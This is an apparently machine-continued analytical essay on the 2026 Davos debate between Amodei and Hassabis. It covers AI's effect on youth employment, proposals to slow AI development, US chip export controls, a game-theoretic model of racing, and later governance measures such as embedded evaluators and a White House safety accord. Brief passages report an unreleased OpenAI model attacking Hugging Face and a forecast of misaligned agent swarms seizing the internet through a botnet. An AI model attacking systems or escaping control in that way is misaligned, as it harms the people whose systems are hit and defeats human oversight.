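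The formula assumes that companies pass their savings on through lower prices, but Genre and Parpais found that the French firms expected no significant fall in their selling prices. Demand for the firms' products would then grow little, and new jobs would have to come from whatever their owners and employees did with the extra income. Those jobs might be in other occupations or countries.

The fallacy is also a weaker objection to Amodei's longer-term worry than to his forecast for 2030. The amount of work is not fixed, but people will not necessarily do the new work. Former farmers found jobs in factories because machines could not yet do those jobs. If AI became better than people at everything, it could do the new work too, leaving people only the work that AI was too scarce or expensive to do, or that customers wanted a person to do.

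The evidence supported Minton Beddoes better on the economy as a whole than on young people. Two months before Davos, a version of the study by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) had found a 16% relative decline in employment among workers aged 22 to 25 in AI-exposed occupations. Critics had "pushed back immediately" when the first version appeared in August 2025, according to Fortune (2026). Amodei agreed with Minton Beddoes that AI had had no effect on the labour market when he made his forecast, and said he had never claimed otherwise. By January he thought that "just a little beginnings of it" might be visible in software and coding.

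### What American payrolls show

Studies of this kind first estimate how exposed each occupation is to AI, usually from the tasks it involves, and then compare employment in more and less exposed occupations, according to Brookings, a US think tank. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used employment data from ADP, the largest American payroll company. They followed the same firms monthly from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time employees in any month, and sorted occupations into five groups by exposure.

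Employment in these firms rose by about 6% between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. Even in the most exposed fifth of occupations, it rose by about 4%. Brynjolfsson and colleagues therefore see no evidence of widespread displacement.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, however, employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed groups of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. If employment in the exposed occupations had kept pace, it would have stood at 110% of its starting level instead of 89%, a shortfall of 19% (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81). Experienced workers had no comparable gap. The shortfall came mainly from less hiring of young people, and redundancies and resignations contributed little. There was no corresponding drop in base pay.

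Roughly half of the 19% gap comes from growth elsewhere, so it does not mean that 19% of young workers lost their jobs. By the new measure, the gap grew from 15% in July 2025 to 19% in June 2026. The earlier figure of 16%, from November 2025, is not directly comparable because it came from a statistical model that adjusted for changes at each firm.

If the gap kept growing by four percentage points every 11 months, it would reach about 36% by mid-2030. That would be a large change, but still less than half. The gap also measures how far young workers have fallen behind others, rather than how many of their jobs have disappeared. Amodei expects the effect to accelerate, so this projection does not refute his forecast, but the pace would have to increase considerably for the forecast to come true.

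The strongest sign that AI is involved is that employment of young workers fell mainly in occupations where people hand tasks over to it. Brynjolfsson and colleagues identified these occupations using Anthropic's records of what people ask Claude to do, which separate requests to do a task from requests to help with it. Where AI mostly complements workers, employment was flat or rising, especially for experienced workers. The researchers suggest that AI can more easily replace written knowledge, which is most of what new graduates have, than knowledge that comes from experience. If so, junior employees need a first job to gain the experience that would protect them from AI.

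They also warn that their results are descriptive and do not estimate AI's causal effect. Exposed and less exposed occupations already followed somewhat different paths before ChatGPT, particularly around the pandemic. The gap shrinks when they account for the education each occupation requires, and is larger in ADP's data than in national surveys.

### Other evidence from 2026

French researchers also found the change in hiring. *Generative AI*, by Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues, published by the Banque de France on 8 October, compared occupations by how easily generative AI could perform or assist with their tasks. It covered more than 1,500 occupations, according to Journal du Net's *Les embauches en CDI des jeunes actifs reculent dans les métiers exposés* (2026). Since November 2022, permanent-contract hiring of people aged 21 to 29 had fallen by 28.3% in the most exposed occupations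 and 7.5% in the least exposed, a difference of 20.8 percentage points. The difference was much smaller for older workers.

That resembles the American result, but it measures hiring, the number of people starting jobs, rather than employment, the number who have one. Hiring can fall by 28.3% while employment falls much less, or not at all. The Banque de France also reports that fewer contracts were ending, and that total employment at firms using AI intensively did not differ significantly from employment at other firms. The headline in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative* was that young people were getting 75,000 fewer permanent contracts a year, but a difference between occupations is not enough to determine how many of those contracts were lost because of AI.

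Researchers used official records of Sweden's entire workforce from 2019 to June 2025 to compare jobs within the same employer, which removes the effect of a bad year for the whole company. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 fell by 6.5% in AI-exposed occupations compared with less exposed ones, according to AlphaGalileo's *Generative AI is making it harder for young people*. Magnus Lodefalk, an economist who worked on the study, thought generative AI was partly responsible for the fall in youth employment, but the researchers linked the overall drop in job advertisements mainly to a weaker economy.

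Canadian evidence suggests that AI plays a smaller role. Mehdi and Frenette's *Canadian employment trends in the era of generative artificial intelligence* (2026), which Statistics Canada published eight days after the Davos session, reports that employment generally grew between November 2022 and December 2025 regardless of how exposed a job was to AI. Academica's *StatCan analysis examines impact of generative AI on workforce* notes that growth was weaker for people aged 15 to 29 than for those aged 30 to 49. But it was also weaker for people without a bachelor's degree, a group one would not expect AI to affect first.

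A later Statistics Canada study of hiring found little evidence that AI was to blame for the decline among young people, according to MoneySense's *Little evidence AI is to blame for decline in youth hiring*. Hiring of young people had also fallen in jobs with little exposure to AI, Head Topics reported in November. The Bank of Canada also saw no broad change in the labour market, though its analysis suggested that finding work in the most exposed occupations might be harder than in 2019.

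### Why it is hard to blame AI for falling hiring

When fewer people leave a company, it has to hire fewer to stay the same size, whether or not it uses AI. This hurts young people most because more of them are looking for a first job. Falling departures may therefore explain part of the French decline, but they would explain the difference between occupations only if departures had fallen more in those exposed to AI.

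AI can also reduce hiring without anyone losing a job. Bill McDermott, chief executive of the software company ServiceNow, told Shontell (2026), in *CEOs at Davos were split on how bad the AI job wipeout*, that he had promised not to lay people off even though AI agents were replacing some job functions. His IT staff now managed the agents or retrained for other roles. If many companies keep their staff but need fewer people, those not yet hired lose out, and there are no redundancy notices to show that AI was the cause.

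The timing of the declines also makes it harder to attribute them to AI. A policy brief from SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research, cites several studies in which hiring of young workers in AI-exposed occupations weakened from 2022. ChatGPT was released only in November of that year, so the timing fits the end of the post-pandemic hiring boom and the rise in interest rates better than it fits AI.

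Remote work may also be a cause. New staff learn a lot by sitting near experienced colleagues, and research described by Dobson (2026), in *Is it AI or is it remote work that’s spiking youth unemployment?*, suggests that working from home weakens the incentive to hire them. AI can help with many of the jobs that people can do from home, so the two effects are hard to separate. Brynjolfsson and colleagues still find a gap after accounting for remote work and excluding technology companies. They also point out that the gap kept widening long after interest rates had peaked, which counts against the simplest version of Minton Beddoes's explanation.

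Comparing companies that use AI with companies that don't can mislead, because companies choose whether to adopt it. A growing firm may buy AI tools because it has money to spend, which would make AI look good for employment. Another firm may stop hiring juniors because it expects to need fewer of them in two years, and would then count as a non-user whose hiring fell. The American and Swedish declines are concentrated where AI replaces tasks and persist within individual firms, so AI probably explains part of them, but nobody has a reliable estimate of how much.

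### Would the public turn against AI?

Minton Beddoes asked Hassabis whether a popular backlash might push governments into doing what he would consider "stupid things". She was thinking of globalisation, which the public eventually turned against after some people lost their jobs in the 1990s and governments did too little for them. Hassabis said there was "definitely a risk" and that fears about jobs and livelihoods were reasonable. He thought the industry should do more work like AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, which he considered an unequivocal good. He said AI companies had to demonstrate such benefits and "not just talk about it". Amodei did not answer the question.

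Fears about AI's effect on jobs were already common. In France, 62% of people thought in 2025 that AI put jobs at risk, according to DG Trésor. Shontell reports that David Sacks, the Trump administration's adviser on AI, thought fears about jobs were greatly exaggerated, but worried that American pessimism could help China win the AI race.

The French figure measures unease, which is not yet the backlash Minton Beddoes described. It also suggests that Hassabis's remedy is incomplete, because new medicines might persuade people that AI is useful but still leave them worried about finding work. The comparison with globalisation raises the same problem, since cheap imports benefited nearly everyone a little but did not win over the people whose factories had closed.

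## What did they say about slowing down, and why did they not do it?

Both men told the Davos audience that they would prefer AI to arrive more slowly, but neither offered to slow his own company down. Hassabis said a slower pace would need coordination. Amodei said rivals abroad were building the same technology, and that an agreement with them would be very hard to enforce. He thought the United States could gain time by refusing to sell China advanced AI chips, but the US government had just decided to allow some of those sales.

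### The exchange

Hassabis brought up slowing down himself. Minton Beddoes had asked about a public backlash, and his answer moved on to competition between companies and between the United States and China. According to the World Economic Forum's transcript, he called international cooperation, for example on minimum safety standards, "vitally needed". He said it might be good to have "a bit of a slightly slower pace", slower even than his own timelines, so that society could get this right, but added that this "would require some coordination".

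"I prefer your timelines. I'll concede," Amodei said. He was saying which future he would like, not giving up his own forecast. A minute later he said he wished they had five to ten years, and then asked the audience to assume that he was right about one to two.

Minton Beddoes described American policy as going as fast as possible while selling chips to China. Amodei replied that withholding chips was one of the biggest things anyone could do to gain time, and asked rhetorically why they couldn't slow down to Hassabis's timeline. "Well, you could just slow down," she said. He said they could not, because "geopolitical adversaries" were building the same technology "at a similar pace". He said that if the United States stopped selling the chips, the competition would be "between me and Demis, which I'm very confident that we can work out".

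At the end of the session, Minton Beddoes suggested that everyone should hope AGI took a little longer. "I would prefer that," Hassabis said. "I think that would be better for the world." She told him and Amodei that they could do something about it.

Hassabis said he would prefer to slow down if there were coordination, and Amodei said he would prefer to if China did not get the chips. Neither said how much he would slow down or who should move first. Amodei publicly called for a slower pace eight months later.

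Hassabis said much the same elsewhere. Semafor's *Google DeepMind’s Demis Hassabis and the paradox of AI progress* reported that shortages of memory chips were already holding AI back, and quoted him as saying, before the trip, that it "may be a good thing that it's not as fast". In Davos, Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked him whether he would advocate a pause if every other big AI company was willing to pause. "I think so," he said. But he thought a pause by one company, one nation or even the whole West would be "no use unless the whole world agrees", at least on minimum standards. The journalist Robert Wright, quoted in *Hassabis on the future of AI* (2026), pointed out that it was easy for Hassabis to say he would support a pause on this condition, because nobody expected all the others to agree any time soon.

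### When would each side slow down?

Game theory, the study of choices that depend on what others choose, helps show when these preferences would lead to action. Suppose two developers, A and B, can each slow down or race. The payoffs below are invented for illustration, with A's first in each pair and B's second. The payoff for racing while the other side slows down is *w*.

| Illustration | B slows down | B races |
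|---|---|---|
| **A slows down** | 4, 4 | 0, *w* |
| **A races** | *w*, 0 | 2, 2 |

Suppose first that *w* is 3, so winning alone is worse than slowing down together, perhaps because hurriedly built AI endangers its makers too. A does better by doing the same as B, whether B slows down (4 against 3) or races (2 against 0). Each side therefore slows down only if assured that the other will, and game theorists call this an assurance game. If A thinks B will slow down with probability *p*, slowing down is worth 4*p* to A on average and racing is worth 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*). Slowing down is better when *p* is above two thirds.

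Now suppose that *w* is 5, because the winner gains a decisive commercial or military advantage. A does better by racing if B slows down (5 against 4) and also if B races (2 against 0). The same is true for B, so both race and get 2 each, although they would have got 4 each if both had slowed down. This is the prisoner's dilemma, and promises alone can't solve it because each side gains by breaking them.

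In both a prisoner's dilemma and an assurance game, each side prefers slowing down together to racing together, so saying that a slower pace would be better for the world is consistent with either. But Hassabis's answer to Chang's question, "I think so", suggests that he saw an assurance game, because in a prisoner's dilemma a company would still want to carry on after all its rivals had stopped. Wright's objection still applies, though, because Hassabis could say this about an imaginary situation without having to act on it.

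Amodei's worry about enforcement matters most in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose A catches B cheating with probability *d* and immediately starts racing again. B then gets 5 if it escapes detection and 2 if A catches it, or 5 − 3*d* on average. B does better by keeping the agreement, which gives it 4, when *d* is above one third. Inspectors could miss some violations, but they would need to catch more as the prize grew. If the prize, *w*, were 10 instead of 5, the threshold would rise to three quarters. A self-improvement loop could make the prize very large and leave little time to respond, which would make an agreement more valuable but harder to keep.

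The tools for catching violations are weak. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that export controls depend on governments being able to check how buyers use chips after a sale, notice when dealers divert them through other countries, and stop restricted buyers from renting equivalent computing power. The controls don't give governments these abilities, and an agreement to slow down would require similar ones. Amodei was right that a slowdown would be hard to enforce, but the export controls he preferred are hard to enforce too.

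Chip controls have an advantage over an agreement because Washington can adopt them without China's consent. They may also help even if some chips get through, because China would still have fewer than it wanted. An agreement that only one side keeps could leave that side worse off than no agreement.

### Would it be between Amodei and Hassabis?

Amodei's plan would change the United States' payoff for slowing down alone. If China lacked the chips to catch up, the United States could slow down and still be ahead, so its payoff might be 3 instead of 0. In the version of the game where *w* is 3, the United States would then do better by slowing down, whatever China did.

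But the United States has more than two AI developers. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2, one of the most capable models in the world, the month before, and Elon Musk's xAI and Meta were also training large models. Hassabis also reported to Pichai, so he did not have the final word at Google. If Anthropic were 90% sure that each rival would keep a promise to slow down, and the rivals decided independently, it would be only 66% sure that Google, OpenAI, xAI and Meta would all keep their promises (0.9⁴). That is just below the two-thirds threshold in the assurance game, while 90% confidence in a single rival would be well above it.

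A more generous reading is that Amodei used "me and Demis" as shorthand for American companies in general. Congress can make rules for all of them and courts can enforce those rules, but they could not do the same for a deal with China. That makes a domestic slowdown easier, but it would need a law, because private talks between two chief executives would not bind the other companies, and an agreement among competitors to hold back their products could break competition law.

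How much a country can slow down alone depends on its lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier since 2023 had come from the United States, and that Chinese models had trailed by seven months on average, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If the leader slows to a fraction *r* of its former speed and the follower does not slow down at all, a lead of *L* months lasts

*L* / (1 − *r*) months.

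To stretch Amodei's one to two years into Hassabis's five to ten, the United States would have to go at a fifth of the speed. If China kept its current speed, a seven-month lead would then last about nine months (7 / 0.8), so Amodei had good reason to say that the United States could not simply adopt Hassabis's timeline. If chip controls also halved China's speed, the lead would last about 23 months (7 / (0.5 − 0.2)), still well short of five years. These estimates assume that followers learn nothing from the leader. The more they copy it, the more they would slow down too, and the longer the lead would last.

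A partial slowdown was also possible. By the same formula, going at half speed for six months would have shortened the United States' lead by three months. Neither man proposed a slowdown of this kind. One likely reason is that an individual company's lead over its American rivals is much shorter than the country's lead over China. On Mowshowitz's reading of its prospectus, Anthropic expected to lose to those rivals if it did not automate AI development. In his answer to Minton Beddoes, Amodei mentioned this competition only to say that he and Hassabis could work it out. For a company deciding alone, it was probably a more immediate obstacle than competition with China.

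Open-weight models further complicate a slowdown. Their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can download and run the models. According to Epoch AI, the best open-weight models have been about four months behind the best closed models on average since January 2026. *How far behind are open models?* puts the gap at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on private tests, whose questions developers cannot see in advance.

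A large part of this supply comes from China. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters. K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published, and Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to scaling01's *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Chip controls may slow the training of later models, but *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (2026) notes that they cannot stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing a model it has already trained. Even if Amodei and Hassabis had agreed to slow down, the rest of the world would have kept access to models a few months behind theirs.

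### Nuclear weapons and North Korea

Minton Beddoes asked Amodei about the administration's argument that selling chips would bind China into American supply chains. He said the argument might make sense for a technology such as telecoms, but he compared selling AI chips to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea because the sale "produces some profit for Boeing", and then celebrating that an American company had made the casings. In another interview that day, he called the sales "crazy" and a mistake with "incredible national security implications", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026).

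Senator Slotkin (2025) had made a similar comparison in a July 2025 letter to the commerce secretary objecting to sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. She asked him to imagine President Truman giving the Soviet Union nuclear material so that it could make more and better bombs.

Nvidia is a major investor in Anthropic, as Semafor's *Anthropic* (2026) notes, so Amodei was criticising one of his own backers. But his company would benefit if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.

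The comparison is exaggerated, because a nuclear weapon is ready to use when it arrives and has no civilian purpose. A chip can run a shopping site or help to design a drug, and training a frontier model takes a very large number of them. If powerful AI is one to two years away, chips sold to China now could help to build it, but if it is ten years away, those chips will be obsolete by then and China will have had time to develop its own.

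Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, had argued in July 2025 for selling China enough chips for its programmers to become "addicted to the American technology stack", according to Rabello (2025), in *Lutnick*. He meant the chips and the software that runs on them. Programmers who learn Nvidia's tools are reluctant to rewrite their work for another company's chips, so each sale could deprive Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese rival, of a customer and of money for research. Washington could also still cut off supplies later. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, argued similarly in April 2026 that "to concede that market" would be a disservice to the country, as quoted in Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

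Lutnick also said, referring to the H20, that China would not get America's best, second-best or third-best chips, and that "fourth best is where we've come out". Five months later the administration approved the H200, which was considerably more powerful, so his original defence no longer applied to the policy.

The plan also needed China to accept dependence, and Beijing did not. On the day Washington eased its rules, White House adviser David Sacks was reported as saying that China was "rejecting" the H200 (Roy, 2026, *Nvidia H200 Chip China Export Review Process Eased by the US*). Later in the year Beijing restricted imports, and Reuters reported in November that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong awaiting shipment to the mainland (AsiaOne, 2026, *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China*).

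Beijing's limits on chip purchases are a problem for both sides of the argument. It is hard to make Chinese customers dependent on the chips when their government restricts how many they can buy. But Beijing evidently did not see the chips as comparable to nuclear weapons, as Amodei did, because a state offered nuclear weapons would be unlikely to leave them in a warehouse. Chinese companies wanted the chips more than their government did, and several large internet firms each obtained about 10,000.

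### American policy in January and in December

The United States has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022. After Donald Trump met China's president, Xi Jinping, in October 2025, his administration began to relax the rules. Trump announced in December that Nvidia could sell its H200 chip to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026).

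On 13 January, a week before the Davos session, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) put this into effect. It began judging applications to export such chips case by case, where its default had been to refuse them. Sellers had to show that exports would not reduce the supply available to American customers, that buyers screened their own customers, and that an independent laboratory in the United States had tested the chips. BIS's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) gives the official reason, that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

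Sales were slow to start. In February, Nvidia had still not accepted some proposed conditions, including checks meant to keep the chips from China's military, according to a Reuters report published by BNN Bloomberg, *Nvidia must live with guardrails around its AI chip sales to China* (2026). Washington eventually approved ten Chinese buyers. Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, but on 17 November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping them. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

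By then the administration was tightening other rules. On 31 May, BIS confirmed in guidance that exporters needed a licence to supply Chinese companies' subsidiaries outside China. BIS had introduced this requirement in 2023, as Greenberg Traurig's *Enforcement Pause Has Limits* explains, but its status had become unclear in 2025. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using chips they already had, according to The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole*.

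A rule that took effect on 19 November went further and covered chips that Chinese companies rent instead of buy. Under the rule, which Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes, exporters need a licence to supply advanced chips to a data centre anywhere if they know it will provide Chinese companies with more than 12 million units of "total processing performance". This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the length of the numbers it handles. An H200 scores about 15,800, so the limit is roughly 760 H200s. Data centres already above the limit have 90 days to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The rule also requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS saw a risk of diversion, though it exempts many American-owned projects.

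In December, American policy was closer to what Amodei had asked for than it had been in January. Chinese companies could not easily rent large numbers of American chips abroad, and Nvidia was not shipping the H200 to China. But the halt in shipments was partly due to Beijing's restrictions, and it could end if either Nvidia or Beijing changed course.

### Do the controls slow Chinese developers?

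The seven-month gap doesn't show why Chinese developers are behind, since American companies also had more money and an earlier start. According to *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (2026), the controls raised costs and uncertainty for Chinese developers, who responded with models that needed less computing power. DeepSeek, for example, trained the models that startled the industry in early 2025 on the H800, a chip Nvidia had designed to comply with earlier limits.

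Some critics think this pressure helped China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) cites a Brookings article suggesting that the controls "may actually be accelerating" Chinese progress, because they forced engineers to use limited computing power more efficiently. In the short run, this gain in efficiency seems unlikely to outweigh the shortage of chips. An efficient laboratory would still do better with more chips, and American companies can copy the methods that Chinese developers publish. The argument is stronger over the longer term, because if Chinese firms cannot rely on American chips, they have a reason to buy Chinese ones, and those purchases help fund better chips.

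The research firm SemiAnalysis estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have also reached China despite the rules, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026). Running them takes more power than a large nuclear reactor typically supplies. SemiAnalysis also counted $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies had delayed or cancelled since the November rule. It expected Chinese laboratories to do more of their training in China and run the finished models abroad.

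Leaks on this scale make it hard to judge the controls by their results. A strong Chinese model does not prove that withholding chips is useless, because its developer may have trained it on chips the rules were meant to block. The smuggling and renting also suggest that Chinese developers found domestic chips inadequate or too scarce, which supports Amodei's belief that a complete ban would hurt. Nobody has shown that the controls, as Washington has enforced them, have gained anything like the years he wanted. The cancelled cloud contracts are an early sign that the November rule may have more effect, but the rule is too recent to have changed what Chinese models can do.

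### Minimum standards and a "CERN for AI"

Hassabis wanted a CERN-like organisation, a kind of cooperation that chip controls can't provide. Minton Beddoes dismissed the idea as unrealistic before either man had mentioned it at Davos. She raised it with Amodei, who talked about chips instead, so Hassabis never defended his proposal on stage.

He described it to Chang that week as his dream. The world's best scientists would take the final steps to AGI together, "in a very rigorous scientific way", and philosophers, social scientists and economists would help decide what people want from the technology. He admitted that international cooperation was "a little bit tricky at the moment".

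A single project would replace the game's two competing players with one. Nobody would need to guess whether a rival had slowed down, because all the researchers would be in the same place. However, the original CERN is a poor guide to how governments could set up such a project. European countries founded it in 1954 to build particle accelerators that none could easily afford alone, and its discoveries had little immediate commercial or military value. For an AI version, companies would have to agree to hand over their most valuable product, and governments would have to agree to share a technology they expected to decide wars. The project would also concentrate power in whoever ran it, and they would have to detect any secret projects outside it.

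Minimum standards are much less ambitious. Each company would keep its own models, but every model would have to pass the same safety tests before release. This would be easier to check than a limit on research, because outsiders can test a model once it is on sale. It could slow everyone down a little without requiring anyone to give up a lead, and Hassabis thought Amodei would support it.

On stage, though, Hassabis spoke of standards "for deployment", which would leave companies free to train and use more capable models internally. The self-improvement loop runs on those internal models, and some of the danger comes from them too. In July, for example, Hugging Face was attacked mainly by an unreleased OpenAI prototype.

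## What have they done about the pace since?

Since Davos, Amodei has gone further than Hassabis on slowing AI down. He called for a slower pace in September 2026, and in November he announced that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. Hassabis proposed a testing body led by the United States and agreed with the direction of Amodei's plan, while Google signed an accord on safety controls that does not limit the pace of development. As of 5 December, no law required any company to slow down, and the steps Anthropic had taken on its own would probably delay the most capable AI by a few weeks at most.

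### From a dropped pledge to binding rules

Anthropic first moved away from a slowdown. Since 2023 its safety policy had committed it to stop training more capable models if its safeguards fell behind, but in February 2026 it dropped its unilateral commitments to pause. This was consistent with Amodei's answer when Minton Beddoes suggested that he could just slow down. But under the old policy outsiders knew in advance when Anthropic ought to stop, and they cannot hold a company to a pause that it takes only when it chooses.

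In June, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei asked for rules that would bind every American developer of frontier models. In his January essay he had wanted transparency laws first, and stronger ones only if stronger evidence appeared. Now he wrote that the risks were "clearly here". His main evidence was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that had shown how much damage frontier models could do to computer security. He also defended having waited, arguing that nobody knew in 2023 and 2024 what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so a law written then might have added paperwork and missed the real risks.

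Amodei modelled his proposal on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Independent testers, which could be a public agency or licensed private organisations, would examine every model trained with more than a certain amount of compute for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk, with safeguards against political favouritism. Developers would also have to protect their models from theft and report serious incidents promptly. Amodei promised substantial money to support the proposal. He said much stricter rules might be necessary, perhaps soon, if AI came to resemble nuclear material more than aeroplanes.

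These rules would hardly have slowed a company whose models passed the tests. They also did little to limit the use of new models to build better ones. Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026) that same month, thought this was the obvious thing to restrict. He suggested that the company with the top-ranked model should agree not to use it for frontier research, while everyone else could, which was the reverse of what Anthropic was doing. Under his proposal, the frontier would stand still "by definition", and no company would gain too much power.

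Howard's definition does not quite work, because a rival with access to the best model could use it to build a better one. Howard did not want a slowdown, and was arguing about what a company would do if it took its own warnings seriously. In November, Anthropic adopted a weak version of the same restriction.

In July, Hassabis told Axios that he wanted a US-led body to test frontier models before release. In Paris he had talked about an international monitor like the International Atomic Energy Agency. A US-led body would be easier to start because nearly all the companies concerned are American, but China would have less reason to join. Like the minimum standards he described at Davos, testing before release would not cover companies' internal use of their models.

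### "We Must Pace the Frontier"

On 12 September Amodei published an essay calling on AI companies to slow the rate at which they improve their models. "Progress will still seem fast," he wrote. He had changed his mind over the previous few months because AI development had accelerated since about the summer and OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face. He worried that in 6 to 12 months, a swarm of equally misaligned but more capable agents could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He gave no calculation for this, but the claim is specific enough to check between March and September 2027.

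He still thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when the Future of Life Institute asked companies in an open letter to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. He asked what anyone would have done with the time, since alignment researchers had so little to study in that year's models.

That is a good argument about alignment research, but a pause would also have given governments time. In June Amodei complained that Congress can take several years to act, and in September he listed public deliberation among the benefits of going slower. Lawmakers who had started in 2023 could have been much further along. Amodei's best reply, also in the June essay, is that it was hard to convince most policymakers that anything needed doing while AI looked like another consumer app. A six-month pause might not have changed that.

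People were already using the term "pacing" when he adopted it. In *The Pacing of the Frontier*, Mowshowitz quotes Daniel Eth, who works on AI safety, comparing a pause to stepping on a car's brakes and pacing to not attaching a rocket engine that would take the car from 65 to 10,000 miles an hour, at least unless the driver can turn it off. Another person quoted there had no idea how anyone would measure the speed limit.

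People also use "pacing" to mean two different things. For Amodei, it means that companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and that outside evaluators confirm they have done so. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when AI above a specified level of capability is developed in a given jurisdiction. A company could satisfy Amodei's definition with good safety work and a short delay, but the delay would count under the other definition only if dangerous AI arrived later as a result. Much of the later argument about Anthropic's measures comes from this difference.

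### The three steps

Amodei's first step is embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outside assessors, such as METR, ongoing access similar to an employee's. They would check that the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Amodei compared them with the supervisors banking regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic committed to this step immediately and unilaterally.

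In the second step, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Amodei warned that some of this would be legally difficult and need government support. In the third, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as possible, with serious attention to verification. He did not insist on taking the steps in order and expected some to be much harder than others.

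So the only step that bound Anthropic does not slow it down. It helps by making the other steps possible, because a company will slow down more readily if it can find out whether its rivals are doing the same. Evaluators who work inside a company are far more likely than outsiders to notice a secret training run, but they may not be free to tell others what they find. METR had extensive access for its autumn assessment of Anthropic, and the company still removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

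Hassabis said of Amodei's proposal that the "direction is correct". This did not commit Google to anything, since he had handed over the daily running of Google DeepMind in August, and agreeing with a direction leaves open how far and how fast to go. OpenAI also wants to pace AI development, according to Mowshowitz. President Trump was hostile, and two days after the essay appeared he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported.

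### The White House accord

Trump nevertheless brought the companies together within the month. On 29 September he and six executives signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. "Super intelligence" is Trump's new name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use it that day.

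The accord has four layers of control for companies that train and deploy frontier models:

1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and how well aligned it is, during training as well as deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and companies should ensure that their models do not hack into systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
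3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of these and makes sure that the company acts on them.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to develop standards. They accepted that turning the measures into law might eventually make sense, but promised to follow them in any case. The accord creates no legal requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, according to Mascellino.

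It improves on Hassabis's Davos proposal in one respect, because these controls start during training, so they should also cover models a company never releases. The signatories include every American developer whose refusal would obviously have hindered a domestic agreement. If they meet regularly with the government's approval, they may find it easier to discuss the coordination that Amodei thought legally difficult.

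The accord's weak point is enforcement. An auditor who finds a serious fault reports to a committee of the company's own board, whose members also have to think about competitors and shareholders. Even a company that followed all four layers could train its models as fast as it liked. The Hitavada's *Tech giants vow to safeguard ‘super intelligence’* (2026) quotes Zuckerberg calling the accord "a start" that the whole industry could agree on.

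That start is also Google's main new commitment since Davos. Pichai called the moment "historic and consequential". His signature commits the company to outside audits and board oversight, but not to delaying a model or to anything like Anthropic's embedded evaluators. Hassabis, who had said he would support a pause if everyone else joined, warned in October that bad regulation would be worse than none. The warning resembles Amodei's reason for not wanting stricter laws in 2023. It gives legislators little help, though it is hard to dispute as a general statement. Hassabis wants testing before release, and the practical question is whether he would rather accept a flawed law that required it or keep relying on the accord.

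### The hotline with China

President Trump and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed in September to set up a channel for AI safety, in the same week as Xi's state visit to Washington, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. They also agreed to call AI "super intelligence". In his November essay, Amodei described the channel as an incident-reporting hotline and welcomed it, citing the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026).

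A hotline is useful if an AI agent starts attacking computers in another country and the government there needs to know quickly whether the attack is deliberate. It doesn't limit anyone's research, and each side still has to decide what to report, so it is the smallest possible version of Amodei's third step. Washington and Moscow opened a hotline in 1963 but did not sign their first agreement to limit strategic missiles until 1972. If Hassabis and Amodei are right about timelines, an agreement on AI would have to come much sooner to be useful.

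### Amodei's proposals for a law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published on 30 November, Amodei (2026) again rejected stopping or pausing AI as "infeasible and undesirable", but wanted companies to slow down enough to get through this stage safely. He proposed that Congress build a law on five principles.

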